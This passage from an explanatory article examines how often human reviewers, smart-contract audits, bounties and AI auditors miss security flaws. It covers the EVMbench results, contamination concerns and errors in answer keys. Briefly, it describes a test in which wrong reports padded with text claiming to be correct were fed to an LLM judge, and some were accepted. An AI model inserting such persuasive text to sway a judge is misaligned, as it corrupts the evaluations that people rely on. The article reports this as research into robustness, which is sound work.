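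Before the researchers mentioned security, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative number. The researchers then warned those who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited them to look again. This time, 13 more found the SQL injection and seven more found the negative number. That left 60 reviewers who had missed their flaw twice, 45 of them in the negative-number group.

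A gap this wide would make the seeding formula inaccurate. If a tester had planted SQL injections to estimate how many negative-number flaws a program contained, the estimate would have been about a third of the true number.

The effect of the warning is harder to assess, because everyone who received it also got a second look at the code, and some might have found the flaw anyway. The later experiment (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022, *Less is More*) avoids this problem by randomly assigning 150 participants to different instructions for a single review. The code, 160 lines for registering website users, had two flaws. It wrote passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Participants decided when they had finished.

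| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

According to the paper's summary, the instruction made detection eight times more likely. That figure compares odds (finds divided by misses), not recall. Reviewers made 8 finds and 58 misses without the instruction, and 44 finds and 38 misses with the instruction and no checklist. The odds rose about eightfold, from 0.14 to 1.16, while recall rose about 4.4-fold, from 12% to 54%.

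That is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. The researchers could not distinguish any added benefit of the checklists from chance, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the code. Some participants said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others did not know that MD5 was unsafe, and the reminder to check the method did not include that information.

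Less direct prompts may have little effect. In *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, researchers primed 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in terms of one of three social identities before they reviewed code. The priming did not significantly change the reviews, and the developers still paid only intermittent attention to security.

Anyone comparing an LLM reviewer with people therefore has to give both the same instructions. If the model is prompted to look for vulnerabilities, the relevant human figure from the *Less is More* experiment is 54%, not 12%. A fair comparison would also need to count false alarms. Braz and colleagues analyzed only whether participants found the two seeded flaws, so a reviewer who flagged half the file could have scored perfectly.

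The 2021 study by Braz and colleagues cites an older experiment in which developers reviewing web code for security were not very effective. None of the 30 developers found all seven known vulnerabilities in a small web application, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

### How far a laboratory review resembles an audit

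None of these scores measures the recall of professional auditors. Most participants were developers and some were students. The 146 people in the vacation experiment included one penetration tester (someone paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses) and one bug bounty hunter. The best hint about specialists comes from the preparation for *Less is More*, when two security engineers tried the task, reading the code before the checklist, and each found both flaws. The evidence is limited to two people and one short program, but it suggests that ordinary developers are a poor stand-in for specialists.

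Time is another large difference. Sharma and colleagues allowed 25 minutes, and half of the Solana reviewers finished within about 52 minutes, while OpenZeppelin's small audit of five files ran for ten days. In *Less is More*, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, though that may be because careful reviewers take longer. Participants also had little at stake. A charity received $5 for each valid participant in the two Java experiments, and nobody would lose money if a flaw got through.

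However, the laboratory task is easier than an audit in some ways. The code is short and self-contained, and every sample has at least one flaw. Sharma and colleagues say they did not test flash-loan attacks and other flaws that require an understanding of a project's economics. The scanner tests left out largely the same flaws. Because some differences between the laboratory and a real audit raise recall and others lower it, it is unclear which setting has higher recall.

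Andreina and colleagues also searched all 6,324 contracts then deployed on Solana for the kind of flaw in `partner.rs` and identified only 14 that very probably had it. Their search was deliberately cautious and may have missed others. After seeing the reviews, they had expected worse, and they think the result is probably due to Anchor, a programming framework that automates some of the security checks. Developers had used Anchor for 88% of deployed contracts but for none of the 14. The test contract was in plain Rust, without that protection. Low recall on a seeded flaw therefore doesn't imply that the flaw is common in deployed code, because other safeguards may stop developers from introducing it.

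Audit contests also don't depend on one person. The 35 Solana reviewers had an average recall of 7%, but together they found at least three of the four flaws. Four of the 35 found the missing signer check, so if ten people like them worked separately, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − (31/35)^10, or about 70%. For the flaw in `partner.rs`, which two people found, the chance is about 44%. Adding reviewers helps only if some of them can recognize the flaw. Someone would also have to sort through the false reports. Five reviewers reported a nonexistent security flaw in `item.rs`, one more than found the missing signer check.

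## What audits and bug bounties have missed

Researchers can calculate recall in an experiment because they planted the flaws themselves. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real contract, because audit reports, attack records and bounty reports include only flaws that someone has noticed.

Suppose auditors report eight serious flaws in a contract, and an attacker later uses a ninth that was in the code they read. Their recall was at most 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. If the code held another seven flaws that no one has found, their recall was 50%. The public record can therefore set an upper limit on an auditor's recall but no useful lower limit. If nobody has attacked a contract, its auditors may have found everything, or it may hold too little money to attract an attacker.

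Counts of vulnerabilities found have the same problem. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, report that the company has found over 700 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities before the code went live. This is good evidence that audits prevent losses, but it doesn't show how many such vulnerabilities the auditors missed.

### Attacks on audited protocols

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) is the largest public comparison of audits and attacks. It covers 23,818 findings that 22 security firms published between January 2022 and March 2026, and 218 attacks from the same period listed in the archive of rekt.news, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts. The attacks caused about $7.76 billion in losses. In 105 of them, the protocol (a set of contracts that together run one service, such as an exchange) had received at least one public audit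 before the attack. Beyer works at Oak Security, an audit firm, and so has an interest in how people interpret these numbers.

| Year | Attacks | On audited protocols | Total losses | Losses at audited protocols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 46 | 23 | $2.91 billion | $1.42 billion |
| 2023 | 53 | 37 | $1.28 billion | $0.82 billion |
| 2024 | 45 | 23 | $1.08 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 2025 | 59 | 17 | $2.36 billion | $1.67 billion |
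| 2026 (to March 27) | 15 | 5 | $0.13 billion | $0.04 billion |
| All | 218 | 105 | $7.76 billion | $4.30 billion |

The 218 cases are all attacks, so the sample leaves out every audited protocol that nobody attacked. The 48% figure therefore doesn't show that audits miss 48% of flaws or fail 48% of the time. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 protocols have been audited, and that an audit cuts the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%. Attackers would then hit 9 audited protocols and 10 unaudited ones. Audited protocols would make up 47% of the victims, even though the audits had prevented nine in ten attacks on them.

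A protocol can be labeled "audited" even if auditors never reviewed the code that failed. Developers may have added that code after the audit or excluded it from the audit's scope.

Many of the losses had little to do with contract code. According to Beyer's tables, stolen private keys accounted for 24.4% of the losses and phishing and other trickery for 19.5%, or 43.9% together. The paper's abstract puts the share at 49.6%, but the tables show that this figure also includes attacks through software suppliers and attacks on the votes that govern some protocols. A single theft made up 18% of all the losses in the study. In February 2025, attackers took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit by tricking the people who approve its transfers. Bybit is one of the 105 audited cases because auditors had reviewed the contract involved, but they had not reviewed the interface that the approvers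 used.

Auditors' record looks less favorable when measured by the number of attacks instead of the money lost. Beyer's wider group accounts for 49.6% of the losses but only 69 of the 218 attacks, or 32%. Most of the other attacks exploited something a reader of the code might have seen, such as a logic error or a missing restriction on who can call a function.

Beyer argues that most of the attacks on audited protocols had causes outside the scope of the audits, but gives details only for the 12 largest. Beyer's text counts nine of the 12 as outside the usual scope, while the accompanying table supports eight. The difference appears to be the lending project FEI/Rari, which lost $80 million to a re-entrancy flaw, a type one would expect an auditor to catch. The 12 largest thefts are also a poor guide to the other 93. Exchanges and bridges (systems that move tokens between blockchains) suffered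 about 60% of all losses in only 21% of the attacks, typically through stolen keys. Smaller thefts may more often involve flaws in contracts.

Beyer writes that in three of the large cases that involved contract code, the vulnerable version came after the audit, was outside its explicit scope, or involved a path through the program that the reviewers had not fully analyzed. The last of these would normally count as a flaw the audit missed.

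### Comparing audited and unaudited protocols

A fairer test includes protocols that nobody attacked. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% had hired an auditor before launch, and about 4% were hacked within six months of launch. In the raw data, audited protocols were more likely to be hacked. The researchers attribute this to selection, since developers of risky or complex protocols have more reason to hire an auditor.

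Researchers matched audited protocols with similar unaudited ones and found no significant difference in the chance of a hack or the size of the loss. In August 2022, the FBI urged investors to check whether a protocol had been audited, and the researchers used this warning as a natural experiment. It seems to have led more protocols governed by their token holders to get audits, but the researchers again found no significant effect on hacks.

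Audits may still help despite this result. Only about 200 of the protocols were hacked, which makes a moderate benefit hard to detect, and the study counted any hack of a protocol, whether or not it exploited a flaw in audited code.

The results for leading audit firms are more encouraging but less consistent. Landsman and colleagues defined a top-tier auditor as one of the three with the largest market share, which measures popularity more than skill. One statistical correction for the choice of auditor showed no significant link between top-tier firms and fewer hacks, but two other methods did show one. One of these two methods relied on the release of ChatGPT, after which protocols with public code were less likely to hire a top-tier firm. It assumes the release affected hacks of these protocols only by changing whom they hired. That is a strong assumption, since ChatGPT could also have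 helped developers fix their code or attackers study it.

### What the auditors of Balancer had read

A detailed published account of an individual case can show whether the flaw was in the code that auditors reviewed. Balancer is an exchange on which people swap tokens through shared pools. On November 3, 2025, attackers drained pools in its second version, Balancer v2, on several blockchains. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quotes an estimate of about $128 million from the security firm Cyvers. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over $125 million, including those of projects that had copied Balancer's code, and says that about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

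The flaw was a rounding error. Before pricing a swap, the contract multiplied the amount a trader wanted to receive by an exchange rate and dropped the fraction, which made the trader's payment slightly too small. Normally this hardly mattered, because contracts count tokens in tiny units and a swap involves an enormous number of them. But the attackers first emptied the pools until a swap of 17 units was significant. In one transaction that Brener and colleagues analyze, the rate was about 1.058, so the contract should have used 17.99 but used 17, an error of more than 5%. The attackers repeated the underpriced swap many times.

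Four audit firms had worked on Balancer v2. Three have published accounts of the attack that describe their own reviews: OpenZeppelin, Trail of Bits (in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025)) and Certora (in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025)).

| Review | Code in scope | What happened to the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenZeppelin, February to March 2021 | The original pools and the central vault | Not yet in the code |
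| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | An early version of Balancer v2 | Not yet in the code; auditors found similar rounding errors |
| OpenZeppelin, August to September 2021 | Changes to one of the original pool types and its math | Present in newer pools outside the scope |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear pools, a newer type | Auditors reported it with "undetermined severity" |
| Certora, 2022 | Stable pools | Auditors missed it |
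| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The type of pool that attackers later drained | The math library was explicitly out of scope |

OpenZeppelin's two reviews of Balancer are the clearest example of why an audit of a protocol may not cover the flaw that attackers later exploit. In the code OpenZeppelin read in early 2021, Balancer's developers had left a comment saying that the rounding would cause no error unless someone replaced the function that supplied the scaling factors. The pools OpenZeppelin reviewed never replaced it. Developers first replaced it in another pool type in July 2021, and then in linear pools on September 1, during OpenZeppelin's second review. They added the pool type that attackers later drained on September 20, ten days after that review ended.

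The October 2021 review is much harder to score. Trail of Bits now says the attackers used the same vulnerability its auditors had reported in the linear pools. At the time, the auditors couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit it there, and they recommended testing the rounding with many different inputs. A judge who looked only for the root cause might count this as a find. If a test's ground truth included only high-severity findings from past reports, it would omit the flaw.

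Certora's review is the most straightforward case of a missed flaw. Its auditors read the code and used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program always satisfies a stated property. They proved that users' balances could never add up to more than the pool's total supply of shares, and that nobody could create new shares without adding assets. Neither property ruled out the attack. Certora writes that it would have exposed the flaw by trying to prove that a trader who swaps one token for another and back never ends up with more than before. It also concedes that simplifying the math library made the proofs easier but could hide small rounding errors.

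All three firms were explaining their own work after a client had lost a lot of money, so they had reason to emphasize the limits of their scope. But outsiders can check the dates and scopes they give against the audit reports, and Certora's account is openly unfavorable to its own review.

Balancer also shows a weakness in Beyer's data. It is missing from the list of the 12 largest attacks on audited protocols, although its losses exceeded the smallest on the list, $80 million. Beyer took the audit labels from the rekt.news archive, which may not have recorded Balancer's audits.

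### THEO, where the cause is unconfirmed

On October 13, 2026, someone created 19 million unauthorized THEO tokens on the blockchain Base. The price of THEO, which belongs to a project called Autheo, fell 92% within a day. *Audited three times, exploited anyway* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the project had passed security reviews by Halborn, CertiK and Avelar Labs. The tokens were reportedly exchanged for about $1.76 million in ether, though Chowdhary had no independent confirmation of that amount.

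Autheo moves THEO between blockchains through a bridge built with software called Hyperlane, and the bridge was the suspected point of attack. Chowdhary sees the case as a problem of audit scope, because reviewers often don't examine how a project has set up its bridge. That may be right, but the cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October, and the flaw could have been in Autheo's own setup or in the shared software. Without knowing the cause and what each audit covered, nobody can tell whether Halborn, CertiK or Avelar Labs missed anything. Under Beyer's method, an attack like this would still count as one on an audited protocol.

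### How many reviewers find the same flaw

Contest records can partly substitute for a complete list of flaws because they show who reported each bug. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues counted the reporters of exploitable bugs in 113 Code4rena contests held between April 2021 and June 2022. Only around a quarter of the bugs had three or more reporters. Just over half had a single reporter, and the contest would have missed each of these if that person had not taken part.

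More recent contests are larger, but sometimes only a few researchers report a serious flaw. In one contest that ended in November 2026, only 13 of 896 researchers reported a particular high-severity flaw, according to *Shuttle* (2026).

These figures are not individual recall rates, which can't be calculated without knowing how many people read the relevant code. Platforms also count participants differently. The security company Zellic warns that some include everyone who clicks a button to join, while others may require at least one submission or one valid finding. A participant might also notice an easy flaw and not report it, because duplicates earn less.

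Code4rena has a bonus that encourages reviewers to look for flaws that others are likely to miss. For each high-risk flaw, a reviewer's score is 10 points divided by the number of duplicate reports, and a flaw with five or more submissions earns nothing toward the bonus.

This makes it harder to estimate the remaining flaws from the overlap between reviewers. Both biases that the 1977 report described for two debuggers probably occur in the same contest, and the public record doesn't show which is larger.

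Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) uses about three years of Code4rena reports to work out the smallest group of participants in each contest who together found every recorded flaw. The average number of participants almost doubled over the period, but the size of this smallest group stayed about the same, which could mean that many of the extra reviewers added nothing new. But an organizer can identify the smallest group only after the contest, and in the same data larger groups generally found more.

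The analysis also measures what a contest would lose without one of its best reviewers. It gives a high-severity flaw 9 points, a medium one 3 and anything else 1. When one of the ten top-ranked reviewers took part, the flaws that only this person found made up 8.9% of the contest's points on average. The ranking comes from the same contests, so some people may be in the top ten partly because they happened to find flaws that others missed, which would make the figure too high. Consensys Diligence, an audit firm that competes with contests for clients, acknowledges that the data can't show whether contests are better or worse than ordinary audits.

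Some types of flaw, such as price manipulation, seem especially easy to miss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied bugs that automatic tools could not detect. Price manipulation accounted for 6% of those from contests, but 34% of those that attackers had exploited or outsiders had reported in deployed contracts. Three-quarters of the price-manipulation bugs in contests had a single reporter, compared with 43% of the bugs in which a contract failed to keep identifiers unique. Similarly, in Beyer's data, price manipulation makes up 4.3% of audit findings but caused 43 of the 218 attacks, or 20%. Part of the difference may arise because attackers prefer flaws that pay well, but the small number of reporters per bug suggests that reviewers also have difficulty finding this type.

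### What a second audit finds

There is much less public data on second audits than on contests. Sherlock compared its audit with one that MoveBit, a competitor, did of the same files. It reports that its team found more significant vulnerabilities and rated them more accurately. The comparison holds the code constant, which the study of attacked protocols can't do. But Sherlock chose the case and judged the results, and a company is unlikely to publicize a comparison it lost.

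Failures become public more often than ordinary second reviews do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe a faulty calculation in the lending protocol Compound that formal verification and nine rounds of auditing missed, and that was discovered only when attackers took more than $80 million. This suggests that repeated reviews can share a blind spot, but the teams may have had different scopes, as Balancer's did, so the case doesn't establish that all nine read the faulty calculation and missed it.

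### What bounties add

A valid bounty report is evidence that auditors missed a flaw if they had already reviewed the same code. Bounty reports are therefore a useful source of natural flaws that got past earlier checks, and Airbnb has used them to test LLM reviewers. Bounty reports are much less useful for calculating how many flaws remain.

Of the 44 bugs in deployed contracts that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied, all from the first half of 2022, outsiders reported 16 and received a total of $14 million, including $10 million for a single bug. Attackers exploited the other 28 and caused losses of about $265 million. A project can fix a reported bug without publishing anything, while a large theft is visible on the blockchain, so 16 out of 44 is not a reliable estimate of the share of flaws that bounties catch. The data also leave out how many of the 28 attacked contracts had a bounty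 at the time.

The researchers then used the patterns they had identified to look for bugs themselves. They found 15 critical ones in real contracts and received $102,660 in bounties. Attackers could have used these bugs to cause losses of up to $22.52 million, about 220 times as much. The finds show that a skilled reader could still discover serious flaws. The gap between the rewards and the possible losses also suggests that a bounty may go unclaimed partly because a person who finds a flaw may be able to make far more money by exploiting it.

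Attackers drained pools on Balancer by exploiting a flaw that had been in its code since 2021, four years earlier. Certora says that every version of the protocol had active bug bounty programs, but does not specify whether they covered the drained pools. Even if no outsider reported the flaw in those four years, the lack of reports would not have been good evidence that the code was safe.

There appears to be no published miss rate for bug bounties. Calculating one would require knowing which attacked protocols had a live bounty that covered the faulty contract, and how many valid reports those bounties had received before the attack. Checking which protocols have a bounty today isn't enough, because many of those bounties would have begun only after the theft. Landsman and colleagues found that a hack raises the probability that a protocol starts a bounty within six months by about 15 to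 20 percentage points, from a baseline of around 10%.

The same study associates adopting a bug bounty with fewer and smaller hacks in the following months. This is the best available evidence that bounties help, but the protocols chose to adopt them and may have improved their security in other ways at the same time. The study also lists Code4rena alongside Immunefi as a marketplace for bounty hunters, so the result may partly reflect Code4rena's contests.

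Bounty platforms hold some of the records that could improve on this, such as private reports and the dates when each program was live, but they also earn money by persuading projects to run bounties. A platform that publishes the total rewards it has paid, or the losses it believes its bounties prevented, is reporting only its successes. To show a miss rate, it would also have to publish the attacks on its clients that used flaws no bounty hunter had reported in time.

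## AI auditors scored against past audit reports

An old audit report can serve as an answer key. A tester gives an AI the version of the code that the auditors read, withholds their report, and counts how many of the listed flaws the AI finds. Unlike the bugs that SolidiFI and MuSe plant, these flaws are natural, and many of them lie in business logic. But the report, like the rest of the public record, is incomplete. And if the report is online, the AI's developer may have included it in the training data.

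### EVMbench

EVMbench is the best-known test of this kind. OpenAI and the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm released it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three modes, in which an AI agent has to detect flaws, fix them, or exploit them on a private test blockchain. In detect mode, which most resembles an audit, the agent gets a project's code but no internet access, looks for flaws that could cost users money, and writes a single report.

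Another LLM judges the results. For each flaw in the ground truth, it compares the official description with the agent's whole report and answers yes or no. Under the matching rule in Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), both descriptions must concern the same underlying flaw in the same code path, and the same fix must solve both. This root-cause match gives credit only when a report explains why the code fails, not merely where. The choice of rule can matter a great deal, as SmartCheck's re-entrancy results in the SolidiFI study showed.

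The Detect score is the agent's recall, the share of listed flaws it finds. OpenAI and Paradigm announced a list of 120 flaws from 40 audits. OpenAI's page now gives 117 flaws from 40 audits, with no explanation for the change, and several later studies still use 120. Most of the flaws come from Code4rena contests. Others come from security reviews of Tempo, a blockchain built for payments.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the best agent at launch found 45.6% of the flaws. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw, without checking the rest of the code. Agents did better in Exploit mode, where the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until they have drained the money. A low Detect score may therefore partly reflect when an agent stops looking, much as human reviewers' results depended on their instructions.

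An agent may also report flaws that aren't on the list. OpenAI says it has no reliable way to tell whether these are real flaws that the human auditors missed or false alarms, so they neither raise nor lower the score, however many the agent files.

### How quickly the first scores went out of date

Peng, Wu and Zhou, of Zhejiang University and the security company BlockSec, ran Detect mode with 26 configurations between February 28 and March 8, 2026. Each configuration combined a model, a harness (the program that lets the model open files and run commands) and, for some models, a setting for how long to reason. The best configuration used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found 57 of the 120 flaws, or 47.5%. Half of the configurations found no more than about 26%.

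Some flaws were still difficult to find at the time. Coinbase Smart Wallet, for example, let an owner sign an instruction to remove whichever owner held a given position in a list. Someone could repeat that instruction on another blockchain, where a different owner might hold that position. Only one of the 26 configurations found this flaw.

Peng and colleagues concluded that AI auditing had a "47.5% detection ceiling". Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) exceeded it a few months later in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, using the same test with models available at the end of May. They also gave the agents a library of 83 audit "skills", which are folders of instructions and checklists published online.

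| Setup | Models from | Flaws found | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best agent at launch | February 2026 | – | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 57 of 120 | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 62 of 120 | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79 of 120 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with audit skills | April 2026 | 97 of 120 | 80.8% |

OpenAI has since replaced even the model in the last row. Anyone who cites EVMbench to argue that AI misses more than half of serious flaws is using a result from early 2026.

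The skills experiment also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened any skills, but its score still changed from 62 to 64 when they were available. In two setups with a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent also opened none, and the scores fell by two and three flaws. The agents could see the skills' names and short descriptions, but most of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.5, which opened skills in all 40 audits, had a far larger gain of 18 flaws. However, some of the skills may have drawn on the same public audit reports as EVMbench, which would have given the model some of the answers.

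A difference of two or three flaws can change a ranking. In Peng and colleagues' results, the configurations in second, third and fourth place found 45, 43 and 42 flaws, mostly in single runs. The harness also affected scores when they ran three models in more than one. Models scored higher in the open-source harness OpenCode in five of six comparisons, by up to 5 percentage points. EVMbench's original ranking generally paired each model with its own company's harness, so it can't separate the model's effect from the harness's.

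### Whether the models had seen the answers

A test is contaminated when its answers appear in a model's training data. OpenZeppelin (2026) raised this problem two weeks after EVMbench's release. EVMbench cuts off internet access, which stops an agent from looking up an old report during the test but can't remove what the model learned earlier. Training data ran to May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and to August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. About 36 of the 40 projects in EVMbench came from contests that ended before August 2025. EVMbench's files include a marker that lets developers exclude them from future training, but the original contest reports are still online.

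Peng and colleagues tried to avoid contamination by collecting 22 attacks that took place after mid-February 2026. They used only models released by February 19, so these attacks are very unlikely to be in the training data. They tested eight configurations, but timeouts and grading failures left some configurations without scores for some attacks.

| Configuration | EVMbench | Later attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
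| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 13 of 20 (65.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools | 37.5% | 6 of 20 (30.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 11 of 20 (55.0%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 27.5% | 12 of 22 (54.5%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra-high effort | 25.0% | 11 of 22 (50.0%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 13 of 22 (59.1%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 21.7% | 10 of 22 (45.5%) |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 9 of 21 (42.9%) |

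Seven of the eight configurations scored higher on the new attacks than on EVMbench, whereas we would expect lower scores if memorized reports had greatly inflated the EVMbench results. This doesn't rule out contamination, because the new tasks may have been easier. Each had only one flaw, which an attacker had already shown to be exploitable. All or nearly all of the configurations found the flaw in six of the attacks, while none found it in four others. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for 13 finds out of 20 runs from about 43% to 82%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorization.

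Rankings changed less sharply between the two sets than they argue. Their example, GLM-5, went from 25th of 26 to seventh of eight, so it was second to last both times. Among the eight configurations in the table, Gemini fell from second place to last and the high-effort version of GPT-5.3-Codex rose from sixth to second, while the other six stayed in the same order. However, 22 attacks are too few to separate neighbors in the ranking.

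A developer can also fit a tool to a test without training a model on the test. *Shuttle*, the November 2026 paper on an AI auditor called LucidScan, describes an early version in which an LLM repeatedly revised the auditor's instructions to improve its results on ten projects. Recall rose from 25.2% to 88.5% on those projects but averaged only 63.9% on four new ones, with a low of 31%. The researchers then hid the code and the known flaws from the model that proposed revisions, and rejected any revision that was specific to one project. The final version averaged 70.3% on 13 projects not used in its development, compared with 28.6% for the original instructions with the same model.

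### Errors in the answer key and the judge

OpenZeppelin's second criticism is that some of EVMbench's ground truth is wrong. Its researchers examined only the part of EVMbench that dates from after August 2025, where memorization was least likely, and concluded that four flaws rated high-severity were not flaws.

In one description, a user could cancel the same order twice and get two refunds. According to OpenZeppelin, the first cancellation erases the record of who made the order, and the contract can't cancel an order without that record. The second supposed flaw was an integer underflow, but the contract's version of Solidity checks for this automatically. The third was a re-entrancy attack, but each repeated call still reduces the attacker's balance, so the attacker can't withdraw more than they own. In the fourth, someone could reuse a signed payment voucher on another blockchain,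 but each signature is tied to a single chain.

Others can check these specific technical objections against the code. But all four concern Tempo's contracts, so they are weak evidence about the Code4rena findings that make up most of the list. OpenZeppelin also sells audits and was about to announce its own AI security work, so it had a commercial reason to question a rival standard.

If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent that correctly judged this code to be safe lost points. Removing the four flaws would change Claude Opus 4.6's score only modestly, from 47.5% to 49.1% if it had missed them all, or to 45.7% if the judge had credited it with all four. Changes of that size could still reorder agents with similar scores. OpenAI and Paradigm appear not to have replied publicly. The official list is now three flaws shorter, but without an explanation it's impossible to tell whether the critique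 contributed to the change.

The judge can also make mistakes. To test it, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 write altered versions of the official findings. One set still identified the right flaw, a second did not, and a third consisted of wrong reports with added text claiming that the findings were correct. Three models judged the reports, and all three accepted all 120 correct ones. GPT-5, the judge EVMbench normally uses, also accepted three of 120 wrong reports and four of 120 with the misleading text, while the two newer models accepted one of each. At its error rate, GPT-5 would have wrongly credited Claude Opus 4.6 with one or two of the 63 flaws that Claude missed.

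This is reassuring about clear cases, but real reports are often partly right. An agent may identify the right function and the mistake in it but get the consequences wrong. In its own tests, Nethermind records such a report as a partial match and doesn't count it as a find. A better check of the judge would compare its decisions on real agents' reports with several human experts' decisions on the same reports.

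*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 541 past attacks without using an AI judge. An agent has to name the faulty function and choose one of five types of flaw, and a program checks both answers. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 37.5%, naming the right function 51% of the time and the right type 56% of the time. It scored 65.8% on EVMbench, but the gap doesn't make either test wrong, since about a fifth of the contracts in CyberChainBench have no public source code and the agent has to work from a reconstruction of the compiled program.

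Automatic checking has its own problems. An agent that always answered "accounting error" would get the flaw type right in 32% of the cases. An agent that explains a flaw correctly may get no credit for its location if the flaw runs through several functions and the agent names the wrong one. An AI wrote the first version of the answer key, and Huang and colleagues fixed 141 inconsistencies in the functions and flaw types when they reviewed all 541 cases by hand.

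### The noise that recall hides

Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) argues against scoring AI auditors on recall alone, because someone has to check everything they report. EVMbench would rank a tool that finds 70% of the known flaws with many false alarms above one that finds 65% with few, and a client who chose the higher-ranked tool would discover the extra work only afterward. EVMbench can't be used to calculate precision because it includes only selected flaws from each audit. A finding that matches none of them may be a real flaw that the original auditors also reported.

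Nethermind sells AuditAgent, an AI auditor that filters its own findings, so this argument helps its product, but its figures are useful. Before filtering, AuditAgent made 3,230 reports on EVMbench's 40 projects, about 81 per project, and found 74% of the listed flaws. Filtering left 798 reports, about 20 per project, and lowered recall to 67%. It removed 2,432 reports but also lost eight or nine of the listed flaws. A score based only on recall would rank the filtered version lower, although many clients would prefer it.

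The number of reports fell by 75%, though a chart in the same article calls this a 75% cut in false positives. By Nethermind's own argument, nobody can tell from EVMbench how many of the discarded reports were false, and some of them described listed flaws.

Gao and colleagues counted the reports that matched a listed flaw for each of their agents:

| Setup, without audit skills | Reports | Reports that match a listed flaw |
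| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 274 | 79 (29%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 170 | 47 (28%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 308 | 62 (20%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 298 | 36 (12%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 387 | 34 (9%) |

These percentages are best read as lower limits on precision, since some of the unmatched reports may be correct. Filing more reports didn't reliably lead to finding more flaws, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro filed the most reports and found the fewest flaws.

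Recall also scores a missed flaw as zero whether the AI auditor said nothing about the faulty code or called it secure. In EVMbench's audit of a project called Sequence, all 26 of Peng and colleagues' configurations missed both listed flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 also described one of the faulty parts as secure. A wrong assurance could do more harm than silence, because a human auditor might then skip that part of the code.

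One remedy is to use complete audit reports instead of a selection, as SCABench, an open-source test to which Nethermind contributed, does so that testers can measure precision as well as recall. Nethermind concedes that SCABench still counts a real flaw as a false alarm if the human auditors missed it. Another remedy is to require proof. Under the rule in the Ethereum Foundation's *triage is the product* (2026), a potential bug found by an AI agent becomes a finding only when a self-contained test reproduces the failure in the real code and runs for someone who didn't write it. This filters out reports that merely sound convincing, but it may also discard real flaws whose failure is hard to reproduce, as Code4rena's similar rule for contestants can.

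### Eight audits by Dedaub

An audit company can check the extra findings properly, because it knows the code and employs people who can judge them. *AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, 2026) describes such a test at the audit firm Dedaub, which had AI agents review the code from eight of its past audits without seeing the reports. The original audits had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days each, and had found 61 serious flaws (critical, high or medium severity). The agents ranged from a leading model with one short prompt to pipelines that mapped the project, searched for flaws in parallel and tried to prove each one. An AI matched the agents' findings to the human reports. For each audit, Dedaub's staff reviewed each agent's ten most severe findings, leaving out any below medium severity.

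Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again in the autumn with newer models. The first two rows cover the six audits of Solidity code, which contained 22 of the serious flaws. The other two audits covered programs written in less common languages for the Sui and TON blockchains.

| Share of serious flaws found | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median agent, Solidity audits | 23% | 45% |
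| At least one agent, Solidity audits | 59% | 73% |
| At least one agent, Sui audit | 3 of 28 | 9 of 28 |

In the autumn, a single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra gave better results than the full pipelines had in June. The best specialized agent still scored higher, at 60% to a plain model's 45%. The most elaborate pipeline cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, while a single prompt cost $13 to $22. Dedaub had rerun that pipeline on only four of the Solidity audits.

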